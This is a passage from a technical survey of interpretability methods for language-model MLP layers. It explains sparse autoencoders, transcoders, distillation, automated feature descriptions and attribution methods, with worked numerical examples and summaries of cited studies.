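| 3 | 97% |
| 4 | 98% |
| 5 | 99.1% |

The experimenter calls this threshold arbitrary, and the percentages may mislead for two other reasons. First, the test compares two predictors with each other, so a feature that neither can predict counts as linear. Second, SAE features are rarely active. If a feature activates at 1 on one token in 2,000 and 0 on the rest, always predicting 0 gives a mean squared error of 0.0005. Such a feature could pass even if the linear map had learned nothing about it. Computing the FVU separately for each feature would avoid both problems.

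Many of the features that failed the test were "outlier" features, which had very high activations on the first few tokens of a text and on the first full stop or line break. In layer 5, the largest gap between the two predictors was 1.56 and the second largest was 0.012, so one feature accounted for most of the layer's average gap.

For the features that passed, the experimenter refitted the linear map with a penalty on the size of its weights, which pushes most of them to zero. One formula from layer 1 was:

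$$\text{output feature 30} = 0.26\,\text{former} + 0.23\,\text{old} + 0.10\,\text{young}$$

Each name stands for an input feature that is active on that word. The output feature is active on all three words, but about half as strongly on "young". The experimenter reads the formula as a weighted OR. Another output feature is 0.68 times a feature for words like "said", minus 0.21 times a feature for such words after a quotation, which the experimenter reads as "said" AND NOT after a quotation.

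These readings go a little beyond the evidence. If no token activates both "old" and "young", an OR, a sum and an exclusive OR all fit the data equally well. Distinguishing them would require an input that activates two of the features at once.

The experimenter also notes that the links are correlational. Suppose two input features are always active together, one with an activation of 10 and the other with an activation of 1, and the layer uses only the weaker one. The penalty favours the stronger one, because it gives the same prediction with a tenth of the weight. The resulting formula would be short and accurate but contain the wrong input. Finding out which feature the layer uses requires changing each one separately.

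### Making the links sparse during training

Farnik and colleagues train Jacobian SAEs in pairs, one on the layer's input and one on its output, and penalise large entries in the Jacobian between their features. They don't fit a separate predictor, because the original MLP layer still computes the output from the input. The links between features therefore come from how the layer responds to changes, not from correlations in the data.

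Farnik and colleagues also checked whether the Jacobian predicts the effect of larger changes. They lowered one input feature's activation by 1 (the median activation was 2.5). For 97.7% of feature pairs, the Jacobian almost exactly predicted the size of the change in the output feature. In a separate check, 88% of the links between single features were linear, and another 10% were flat up to a threshold and linear beyond it.

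The tests changed one feature at a time, so a linear result doesn't mean the whole layer is linear. For example, the product x₁x₂ is linear in x₁ when x₂ is fixed, but its slope is x₂, so it changes with x₂. Similarly, the link between two features can be a straight line on every input and still have a different slope on each.

Farnik and colleagues also ran the method on models with random weights. The Jacobians were much sparser in the trained models, which suggests that the method detects something the models learned.

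A sparse Jacobian is only a proxy for a small set of links that matters to the model. *SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly by ranking the links between two SAEs, cutting the weakest ones and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. The test used a toy model with four layers and 216,000 parameters. Summed over its MLP layers, Jacobian SAEs did 8.5% better than ordinary ones, although they were better only in the two middle layers and worse in the first and last. The gain is modest for a method designed to make links sparse, but a result from a model this small is only suggestive.

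### Training a sparse copy of the layer

Another approach is to train a wider MLP to imitate the layer and penalise its activations, so that few of its units are active on any token. Training one network to reproduce another's outputs is called distillation, and the two networks are the student and the teacher. Chalnev, in *Sparse MLP Distillation*, tried it on the second MLP layer of a small model trained on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. The student had four times as many hidden units as the layer, and its training minimised

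$$\text{mean squared error} + \lambda \sum_i a_i$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $\lambda$ was 0.0002.

The motivation was that an SAE may find features of the activations that are unrelated to the layer's function. A student that reproduces this function should need only the features that the function uses. Chalnev reasoned that two MLPs with the same input-output behaviour are probably doing the same thing. Olah questions this assumption for transcoders. Barez and colleagues point out that it could matter for safety, because researchers who find no circuit for deception in a stand-in can't conclude that the model has none.

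The student learned two kinds of units. About 29% had almost the same writing direction as one of the original neurons, which is roughly one copy per neuron. (Later work finds copied neurons in transcoders too.) The other units were active less often and were easier to interpret. Chalnev graded units by hand on a scale from 0 to 4, and the copies averaged 1.2, the other units 2.8 and the features of an SAE 3.2. The copies also accounted for most of the student's reproduction of the layer's output, so the more interpretable units explained only a minority of that output.

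The student's reconstruction error was at least 3.30, compared with 1.08 for the SAE. The comparison somewhat favors the SAE, because it receives the activations it reconstructs, while the student must compute the layer's output from the layer's input.

Chalnev concluded that a stronger penalty wouldn't help, because it raised the error and left more units permanently inactive. Nabeshima disagreed in a reply, based on similar students with 20,000 units trained on a four-layer TinyStories model. With a higher penalty, the copies had almost disappeared and nearly all the active units seemed interpretable. Replacing a layer with its student recovered 81% to 96% of the increase in loss that deleting the layer would cause. The results are compatible, since they come from different models and a student can have a high reconstruction error while preserving what the model needs to predict text. Nabeshima's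 conclusion has held up better, and researchers now call a wide, sparse student of this kind a transcoder.

### Why the test inputs matter

Boix-Adsera (2025), in *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM*, used distillation to test the hypothesis that ordinary MLP layers in trained models behave approximately like mixtures of experts. In a mixture of experts, a router selects a few small networks, called experts, for each input and leaves the rest off.

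The experiment used the middle MLP layers of three models with 70 to 410 million parameters, and about four million training tokens from Wikipedia. Boix-Adsera compared two types of student with the same number of neurons active on each token. One was a mixture of 10,000 or 100,000 single-neuron experts, plus a small network that was always on, and the other was an ordinary dense MLP.

On real activations, the mixtures did clearly better. In some cases they matched a dense student with eight times as many active neurons. A mixture with 256 active neurons left only 2.3% of the variance unexplained in the 70-million-parameter model. The mixtures are simple only in how many neurons they use at a time, since they have more neurons in total than the layers they imitate.

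Boix-Adsera then replaced the inputs with random Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. The layers were unchanged, but the mixtures' advantage disappeared, so it must depend on structure in the real inputs beyond their mean and covariance.

Boix-Adsera's proposed explanation is that real activations are approximately sums of a few dictionary directions, as SAEs assume. For example, if a layer copies its input and each input is one of 512 perpendicular directions, a mixture of 512 single-neuron experts can copy any input with one active neuron, while a dense MLP needs 512. Boix-Adsera proves that when inputs are Gaussian and spread evenly in all directions, a mixture can't copy them closely with fewer active neurons than half the number of dimensions, unless the number of possible combinations of experts is enormous.

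In this example, all the sparsity is in the inputs, and the layer has no separate experts. A sparse student's success therefore shows that a sparse description works on the inputs the layer normally receives, not that the layer is organised like the student. Such a description may be all that someone studying ordinary text needs.

Using the same student to predict the effects of an intervention is riskier. Ablating a feature or adding a direction can give the layer a vector that no text would produce, and a good score on held-out text doesn't guarantee accurate predictions for such vectors. A predictor meant for this purpose needs to be tested on activations altered in the same way.

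A predictor can also be less accurate on kinds of text it wasn't fitted to. Whipp found that the same layers were linear on Wikipedia, *Moby-Dick* and a book of mathematical puzzles, with correlations of at least 0.95 between the profiles. But Whipp fitted new maps for each text, so this doesn't show that a map fitted to one kind of text works on another. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) tests this with models trained on balanced brackets and on computer code. Simplified versions matched the original models closely on familiar data but less closely on new data, such as unfamiliar programming languages. The originals often generalised better, so a researcher who studied only the simplified versions would have underestimated what the originals could do.

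## Finding features in the layer with sparse autoencoders

The experiments that predicted output features from input features used features that SAEs had already learned. An SAE learns features from recorded activation vectors alone, without labels or predefined concepts.

### Equations and training

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation vector $x$ into feature activations, and a decoder, which adds up the features' directions to rebuild $x$. Bricken and colleagues used this version:

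$$f(x) = ReLU(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f(x) + b_d$$

Each feature has one row of $W_e$, which determines when it is active, and one column of $W_d$, which is its direction. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, which pushes activations towards zero. A larger $\lambda$ makes the activations sparser.

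Researchers want to reduce the number of active features, but gradient descent can't minimise a count directly, because small changes in an activation usually leave the count the same. The L1 penalty is a substitute that penalises total activation instead. It has the side effect of making activations too small, which is called shrinkage. Suppose $x$ is 2 units along the direction of a single feature, and $f$ is that feature's activation. The loss is then $(2 - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = 2 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the activation is 1.8 instead of 2. Training could also lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every activation and doubling the length of every direction, so Bricken and colleagues fixed the directions at unit length.

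Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) dropped the sparsity penalty in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*. Their TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero, so L0 is $k$ by design and training only has to minimise the reconstruction error. The drawback is that a simple token gets as many features as a complicated one. The BatchTopK variant picks the largest activations across a batch of tokens, so the number of features can vary between tokens.

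A third method gives each feature its own threshold $\theta$. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) replaced the ReLU with a JumpReLU, which leaves a number unchanged if it is above $\theta$ and otherwise sets it to zero. For example, the encoder's sum for a feature might be 2 when the property is present and 0.3 when it is absent. A ReLU leaves a false activation of 0.3. Lowering the bias by 0.3 removes it but also reduces the true activation to 1.7. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 removes the false activation and keeps the true one at 2.

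JumpReLU SAEs penalise L0 itself. On a single token, a tiny change in a feature's threshold almost never changes the loss, so the gradient is zero. The average loss over many tokens does change, because a few tokens always have pre-activations close to the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the gradient from those tokens. Training raises the threshold if dropping the feature on them would reduce the penalty more than it would increase the reconstruction error. On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK SAEs at the same L0, and their features were about as interpretable.

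In wide SAEs, many features stop activating during training. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features were "dead" in this sense without countermeasures. In a 16-million-feature SAE trained on GPT-4 activations, they reduced the share to 7%, partly by adding a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct the SAE's remaining error.

They also warn against treating better reconstruction at a given L0 as the goal. An infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving every possible vector its own feature, but this wouldn't explain anything.

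### Input, hidden activations or output

An SAE can reconstruct the MLP layer's input, its hidden activations (the neurons' values after the activation function) or its output, and this choice determines what the features can explain.

An SAE on the layer's output is useful for studying what later layers receive, but it can't show how the layer computed that output. If a different layer produced the same outputs, the same SAE would fit them equally well.

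An SAE trained on the layer's input describes the information available to the layer, including what earlier layers wrote for other layers to use. It can't show which parts of that information this layer uses.

Hidden activations are closer to the computation. They map linearly to the layer's output, so multiplying a feature's direction by $W_{out}$ gives exactly what the feature adds to the residual stream. It is still difficult to explain how the input activates a feature, because a feature can combine many neurons, each with its own threshold.

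Hidden activations also contain information that never leaves the layer. If two neurons have the same writing direction, only the sum of their activations reaches the residual stream, but an SAE on the neurons has to reconstruct both activations. In GPT-2 small, 3,072 neurons write to a stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations have no effect on the layer's output, and an SAE on the output doesn't use features to represent them.

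Many SAE studies use the residual stream between blocks rather than the MLP layer itself. In the residual stream, the layer's output is mixed with everything else written so far. Methods don't always transfer between the two sites. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) used the same weights for the encoder and the decoder, which did no harm on the residual stream but sometimes worked less well on MLP activations.

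### The 2023 study of a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on the hidden activations of their one-layer, 512-neuron model. In such a small model, a feature's effect on the predicted next token is almost linear and therefore easy to calculate. They used 8 billion activation vectors, and their main run had 4,096 features. Of these, 168 were dead and another 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million.

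One of the most closely examined features responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this feature is active. The share rises to 98% at high activations and falls to 25% when the feature is barely active. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and fixing it at a high value changed the model's generated text in a way consistent with this interpretation.

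They chose that feature because it was easy to check, so they also rated a broader sample. One of the authors scored 412 ranges of activation from 162 units without knowing which units were neurons and which were features. A score above 8 counted as quite interpretable, and 0 meant that the rater couldn't form a hypothesis. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. The sample included weak activations because many polysemantic neurons look consistent if you read only the text that activates them most.

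When the SAE's reconstruction replaced the hidden activations, the model kept 79% of the improvement in loss that the MLP layer provides. With an SAE of 131,072 features, it kept 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues caution that explaining each further part of the loss probably takes more features than the last.

The best evidence that the model uses these features is their effect on its predictions. The SAE was trained only on the activations, so it could not have fitted the features to their later effects. But the study doesn't explain how the layer recognises Arabic, because the SAE's input comes from neurons that have already responded to it.

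The study also showed that the features an SAE finds depend on the size of its dictionary. With 512 features, only one responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as text. With 4,096, three did: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. Even SAEs of the same size can learn different features from the same data.

### Describing features and scoring the descriptions

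Nobody can read examples for millions of features, so researchers have language models describe them. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the usual procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, where they applied it to neurons. GPT-4 read passages on which a neuron was active and wrote a short description. It then used only the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other passages. The correlation between predicted and real activations is the description's simulation score. OpenAI published descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in a GPT-2 model. Just over 1,000 scored at least 0.8, and the researchers called most of those neurons "not very interesting".

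Simulation is expensive because it needs a prediction for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, proposed several cheaper tests, most of which ask a model to sort examples. They compared the scores with human ratings of 81 descriptions:

| Test | Task | Correlation with human ratings | Cost per 100,000 features |
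|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the activation on each token | 0.60 | $3,600 or more |
| Detection | Pick out the passages that activate the feature | 0.59 | $588 |
| Fuzzing | Pick out the passages with the right tokens marked | 0.69 | $676 |
| Embedding | Rank passages by their similarity to the description | 0.32 | about $50 |

By these measures, SAE features generally do better than neurons. Cunningham and colleagues also compared SAE features with random directions and two standard statistical decompositions. They scored much higher in early layers, but the advantage almost disappeared by the final layer. This may be because late features are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output than by what activates them.

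A description can score well and still be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that is active on "stop" only in phrases like "don't stop" and "can't stop". Suppose the description is "the word *stop*", and the test has 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 random ones. Hardly any of the random passages will contain "stop", so the description will sort nearly all 100 passages correctly. But if only one "stop" in ten follows "don't" or "can't", the description is wrong about 90% of the word's occurrences. Including passages with "stop" in other phrases would expose the problem.

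Descriptions can also be too narrow. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based only on a feature's strongest activations did worse on weaker ones. One remedy is to revise a description after testing it. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) uses an AI agent that proposes several hypotheses about a feature, then refines and ranks them.

All the tests in the table measure whether a description predicts when a feature is active, which is only weak evidence about what the feature does. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) checked neuron descriptions written by GPT-4 by intervening on the neurons. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind the descriptions implied.

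SAE features have done somewhat better on a related test. Bricken and colleagues gave Claude a description of a feature or neuron and asked which tokens that feature or neuron makes more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

A low score doesn't prove that a feature is meaningless. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, but no simple description covers the text that activates it. To catch such cases, they changed a feature's activation and scored how well a description fitted the text the model then wrote. On average, features with low fuzzing scores scored slightly higher on this test.

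### SAEs on random networks

A description score that measures what a model has learned should fall when the model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the original models and on copies with random weights, then scored 100 features per SAE by fuzzing. For the larger models, the originals and the random copies had similar scores. Scores fell to about chance only in another control, which gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

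That last control suggests an explanation. Each word still enters a random network as the same vector every time, and most words are rare. An SAE can therefore learn a feature for a single word, and "the word *serendipitous*" would accurately describe that feature. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy models that random networks can make their inputs look sparser, but they do not settle which effect matters more.

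Bricken and colleagues had run a similar control in 2023 and reached a more favourable conclusion. They shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and trained an SAE on the result. Many of the SAE's features responded to single tokens, and the researchers couldn't interpret most of the rest. The two results are compatible, since Heap and colleagues also found that random networks scored lower than trained ones in their smallest models.

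Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while in random models they stayed tied to one or a few. The paper also cites work on chess, where SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. The problem is therefore with average description scores, which count a feature for a single word as much as one for an abstract concept. The paper doesn't conclude that SAEs fail on trained models.

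### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model and randomised part of the SAE instead. Working mainly on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, they fixed either the decoder or the encoder at random values and trained the rest. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions could change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

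The soft-frozen SAEs performed nearly as well as ordinary ones. Their descriptions were 88% accurate, compared with 90% for ordinary SAEs, and they explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85%. They did at least as well on a test of editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it says Parisians speak.

However, these SAEs are far from random. A cosine similarity of 0.8 lets training determine 36% of a direction's squared length, and the encoder is trained without restriction. Fixing the decoder completely reduced the explained variance to 58% and the editing score from about 0.73 to about 0.6. With the encoder fixed, only about 30% of features had descriptions more than 70% accurate.

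The comparison most undermines sparse probing, which tests whether a single feature can identify a concept such as positive sentiment. An SAE with a completely fixed decoder matched an ordinary one on this test, with 70% accuracy. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of features, almost any given concept will match some of them by chance.

They call their results a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs. They also found that SAEs trained on synthetic data could reconstruct their inputs well without recovering the known features. They didn't test transcoders.

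### SAE features as inputs to a classifier

Testing whether the features are useful is another way to avoid judging descriptions. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, for example to detect whether a text is grammatical. If SAE features correspond to the model's concepts, a probe that uses a few of them should need less data and be less affected by noise than one that uses the raw activations.

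Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 datasets, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. They compared SAE probes with logistic regression and four other standard methods, including when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced, labels were wrong or test data differed from the training data. To imitate a practitioner's choice, they usually picked the method that did best on validation data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. Adding SAE probes to the options didn't improve the average result in any setting, and with plentiful data it made the result slightly worse.

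One feature shows why SAE probes did badly on unfamiliar data. It identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64. The feature wasn't active on the French phrase, so its natural description, "mentions of living rooms", was too broad.

An earlier Anthropic study found a slight advantage for SAE probes, but on a single dataset. It also combined features from every token of a text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token. When they adopted the Anthropic approach, the share of datasets on which SAE probes performed best rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when the competing methods also used every token. Gallifant and colleagues (2025) also reported an advantage, on safety-related data, but compared their SAE probes only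 with single-token baselines.

Kantamneni and colleagues don't see their results as a reason to reject SAEs entirely. Even a model's true features might help a classifier only slightly, because logistic regression can already use any direction in the activations. Doing worse than logistic regression therefore doesn't show that an SAE's features are wrong, but it removes one possible argument for them.

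An SAE feature helped the researchers find labelling errors in a well-known grammar dataset. The feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, and where it conflicted with the dataset's labels, the labels were often wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, it was considerably more accurate than a logistic regression probe. But the researchers later found the same errors by reading the sentences where the probe's predictions conflicted with the labels.

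## Approximating direct contributions through the nonlinearity

An SAE on an MLP layer's output can show that a feature is active without showing which parts of the layer's input activated it. To find out, researchers divide the credit for an output among the inputs. In a linear formula such as y = 2a + 3b, the first input contributes 2a and the second contributes 3b. No single linear formula describes an MLP layer for every input, so each method has to treat the layer as linear in some way, and the methods can disagree even about a single neuron.

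### From the layer's output to the next token

Dividing credit is easier after the layer than inside it. A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, which is the dot product of the final residual stream with a direction for that token. Because the stream is a sum, the logit is one too. Direct logit attribution credits neuron $i$ with

$$c_i = \frac{a_i\,(w_i \cdot u_t)}{s}$$

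where $a_i$ is the neuron's activation, $w_i$ its writing direction, $u_t$ the token's direction and $s$ the scale that the final normalisation divides by.

For example, on the input (2, 1), neuron A of the two-neuron layer writes (0, 4) and neuron B writes (1, 0). If the token's direction is (1, 1) and we ignore normalisation, the logit is 8. The original stream contributes 3, neuron A 4 and neuron B 1.

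This accounting is exact as long as $s$ is held at its actual value. But it covers only the direct path to the output, so it leaves out any effect a neuron has through later layers. Removing neuron A could therefore change the logit by more or less than 4, because the outputs of later layers may also change. The same calculation gives a neuron's direct contribution to a later neuron or feature, with that unit's reading direction in place of $u_t$.

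### Gradient times input

Passing credit back through the layer's own neurons requires some treatment of the activation function. The simplest is to multiply each input by the derivative of the output with respect to it:

$$c_j = x_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}$$

The contributions add up to the output exactly if scaling the input by any positive factor scales the output by the same factor. This is true of ReLU networks without biases. Three small cases, with inputs already multiplied by their weights, show what can go wrong.

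A ReLU neuron with inputs of +3 and +2 and a bias of −4 outputs 1. Both derivatives are 1, so multiplying each input by its derivative gives contributions of 3 and 2, and the bias contributes −4. Yet removing either input switches the neuron off and lowers the output by 1. The neuron behaves like an AND, so ranking one input above the other is misleading as an account of what happens when an input is removed. The derivatives do predict the effect of small changes, since lowering either input by 0.5 lowers the output by 0.5.

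With inputs of +3 and −5 and no bias, the neuron's sum is −2, so it is off. Both derivatives are 0, so both inputs get an attribution of 0. But the −5 alone keeps the neuron off, and removing it would raise the output to 3.

The last case is a product, as in a gated layer. A gate of 2 and an up-projection of 3 give an output of 6. The output's derivative is 3 with respect to the gate and 2 with respect to the up-projection, so multiplying each value by its derivative gives each factor a credit of 6, or 12 in total. Each credit correctly measures how much output we would lose without that factor, but the two can't both be shares of an output of 6.

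Gradient times input can also give a contribution the wrong sign when the activation function is smooth. For example, SiLU(−2) is about −0.24, but the slope there is slightly negative, so gradient times input gives +0.18.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients average the derivative along a straight path from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$c_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

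The contributions add up exactly to $f(x) - f(x')$, even when the function has thresholds or products. In practice, researchers average over a limited number of points, often ten, so the result is approximate and takes several times as much compute as a single gradient.

In the case with the bias, moving both inputs up from zero together turns the neuron on only in the last fifth of the path, so the contributions are 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to the output of 1. For the product, the contributions are 3 and 3. But the neuron with inputs of +3 and −5 is off along the whole path, so both contributions are still zero.

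The credit each input gets depends on the path. If the +3 stays in place and only the other input moves from 0 to −5, the neuron is on for the first 60% of the path, and the −5 gets a credit of −3. Moving one input at a time always gives the exact effect of removing that input, but each input then needs its own path, and the credits no longer have to add up to the output.

### Freezing part of the layer

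Another option is to hold the nonlinear part of each operation at its current value and treat the rest as linear. For instance, SiLU(z) is z multiplied by a number between 0 and 1. If we freeze that number, SiLU becomes multiplication by a constant, and the credit at −2 is the correct −0.24.

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, froze the gates, attention weights and normalisation scales of whole language models in this way. The output $y^*$ for a particular sequence is then a sum of matrices times the token vectors:

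$$y^* = \sum_i J_i^+(x^*)\,x_i^*$$

The matrices $J_i^+$ are the Jacobian of the partly frozen model. On models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, the formula reproduced the output with a relative error of about one in a million, while the ordinary Jacobian did not. However, the formula holds only at that exact input.

Freezing the gate also means that it gets no credit. In the product example, the up-projection would get all 6. Relevance patching, or RelP, divides the credit equally instead. It comes from an older family of methods for image classifiers, layer-wise relevance propagation, which Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, adapted to the study of language model components. RelP freezes attention weights, normalisation scales and the multiplier inside SiLU, and halves the gradient through each factor of a product. The credit for a unit $v$ is

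$$c(v) = \bigl(v(x) - v(x')\bigr)\,\frac{\partial m_{frozen}}{\partial v}$$

where $m_{frozen}$ is the quantity to explain, such as a difference between two logits, computed in the partly frozen model. The baseline value $v(x')$ comes from another prompt or is zero. With a zero baseline and no biases, the credits for a layer's inputs add up exactly to its output.

Two methods can divide a neuron's activation among its inputs differently, even when each method's contributions add up exactly to the activation. For example, the gated neuron with gate weights (1, 1) and up-projection weights (1, −1) has an activation of about 2.86 on the input (2, 1). Golden's method credits the inputs with 5.72 and −2.86, while RelP credits them with 3.81 and −0.95. Both pairs add up to 2.86, and the difference comes from a choice about how much credit to give the gate.

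The table compares the methods on the three cases. For a ReLU, RelP gives the same result as gradient times input.

| Case | Output | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients from zero | RelP | Output lost by removing each input alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 and +2, bias −4 | 1 | 3 and 2 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 3 and 2 | 1 and 1 |
| +3 and −5, no bias | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and −3 |
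| Gate 2, up-projection 3 | 6 | 6 and 6 | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 | 6 and 6 |

None of these methods reproduces the last column in every case. The entries in that column need not add up to the output, so they don't divide the credit for it either.

### Comparing the credits with interventions

Activation patching ablates a unit by replacing its activation with the value from another prompt. Each unit needs its own run, so researchers often use attribution patching instead, which estimates the effect by multiplying the change in activation by a gradient. It covers every unit with two forward passes and one backward pass.

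Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with the real effects of patching, using 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts and eight models. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the real effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP, which takes no more compute. The gains were smaller for attention outputs. They scored whole layer outputs at each token, so they didn't test how well RelP attributes a layer's effect to its individual neurons.

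Plain gradients sometimes work nearly as well as integrated gradients. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares methods by how well the circuits they select preserve a model's behaviour. On subject-verb agreement, gradient times input and integrated gradients scored almost the same, such as 1.21 and 1.25 on one variant (higher is better). On four arithmetic tasks, however, gradient times input scored only 0.14, while integrated gradients scored between 0.91 and 1.20. Good results on one kind of task are therefore weak evidence that a gradient method will work on another.

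The evidence on whether RelP beats integrated gradients is more mixed. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found the two about equally good at selecting SAE features in Pythia-70M. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that RelP did better in almost all tests on Llama 3.1 8B, including those on circuits of individual neurons. It did not do better for SAEs on the residual stream. RelP needed one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients.

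Researchers must also decide whether to count effects that pass through other MLP layers. *ADAG* (2026) blocks gradients through the layers between two neurons, so the link between them measures only a direct contribution. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tests how much this choice affects the ranking of neurons in Pythia-1B. All 18 neurons in its final circuit were among the top 35 whether or not the ranking included effects through later MLP layers. The study also recomputed the scores with integrated gradients to check that freezing hadn't biased the ranking, which is a sensible check for anyone using RelP.

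### Tracing SAE features through a linearised layer

A two-week research project in early 2024 used gradients to explain how models with one and two layers compute particular SAE features. The researchers chose a token $x_0$ on which a feature was strongly active and calculated

$$n = \nabla_x\,\bigl(w_{enc} \cdot h(x)\bigr)\Big|_{x = x_0}$$

Here $h(x)$ is the vector that the SAE reads, and $w_{enc}$ is the feature's row of the encoder. The result, $n$, is a direction in the residual stream before the MLP layer. Its dot product with a token's embedding, or with an attention head's output, estimates how much that component contributes to the feature. The researchers could therefore rank all 48,262 tokens in the vocabulary by this estimate without running the model on each one.

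One feature seemed to respond to an opening bracket followed by a quotation mark, as in computer code. The ranking also put a Hindi letter near the top, which the usual list of examples had missed. When the researchers ran the model on that letter, the feature was active, though less strongly.

The method can mislead, as it did for another feature, which responded to the "'t" in words like "doesn't". On one example, the linear estimate of attention's contribution was only 0.34, excluding the start-of-text marker. But when the researchers swapped in the attention output from a prompt where the feature was inactive, the feature's activation changed by 1.12. The swap includes nonlinear effects that the estimate omits.

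Estimates for large changes were also unreliable in the two-layer model. For a feature that responds to an apostrophe in code, the method predicted that the token "VERY" would increase the activation. When the researchers gradually changed the direct-path embedding from that of the apostrophe to that of "VERY", the activation rose at first, as predicted, and then fell.

They also measured how much $n$ depends on the chosen token by calculating it for the same feature on 48 examples. The average cosine similarity between the directions was 0.70 among the 24 examples with the highest activations, but 0.11 between those and the other 24. A single direction may therefore roughly describe what strengthens a feature that is already active, but it is a poor guide to what would activate the feature elsewhere. The neuron with inputs of +3 and −5 is a simple example of the same problem.

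Comparisons with ablation fitted this pattern. The linear estimates generally agreed best with ablation on the most strongly activating examples, and for the two-layer feature the agreement dropped sharply across a wider range of examples. The researchers recommended freezing the normalisation scale, although this helped with some features and made the estimates useless for one that responds to "it is". The project covered only five features, chosen informally. It shows that linearisation can produce good hypotheses, but each one still needs a causal test.

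### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) extended this kind of tracing to a whole model. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, and rewrote each activation vector as the SAE's reconstruction plus its error. Because the error is included, the rewritten model computes exactly what the original does, and the method approximates only the credit assigned to each node. The errors are nodes in the circuit alongside the features, which shows how much of a behaviour the features fail to explain.

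The main test was subject-verb agreement. The prompts came in pairs, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and the quantity to explain was the model's preference for one verb form over the other. Marks and colleagues scored each node by integrated gradients between the two prompts. Attribution patching was usually accurate too, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. For a link from an upstream node $u$ to a downstream node $d$, the score was

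$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,\bigl(u_{patch} - u_{clean}\bigr)$$

where $m$ is the quantity to explain and the derivatives come from the original prompt. Between two points in the residual stream, they subtracted the effects that pass through the attention and MLP layers, to avoid counting them twice. The links through an MLP layer therefore depend on its local slope, even though the node scores average over a path.

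Fewer than 100 nodes preserved most of the model's performance on the task. Preserving half of the performance took about 1,500 "neurons", a word Marks and colleagues used for any single coordinate of a vector, including coordinates of MLP outputs. They measured performance from layer 2 onwards because earlier parts of the circuit respond to specific words that may not appear in the test sentences.

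The small circuits also rely on unexplained parts. The errors made up 1% to 15% of the variance. Removing those in the residual stream severely damaged performance, while removing those in MLP and attention outputs did less harm. In one case study, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold to get a circuit small enough to label by hand. It had 86 nodes and preserved only 21% of the performance.

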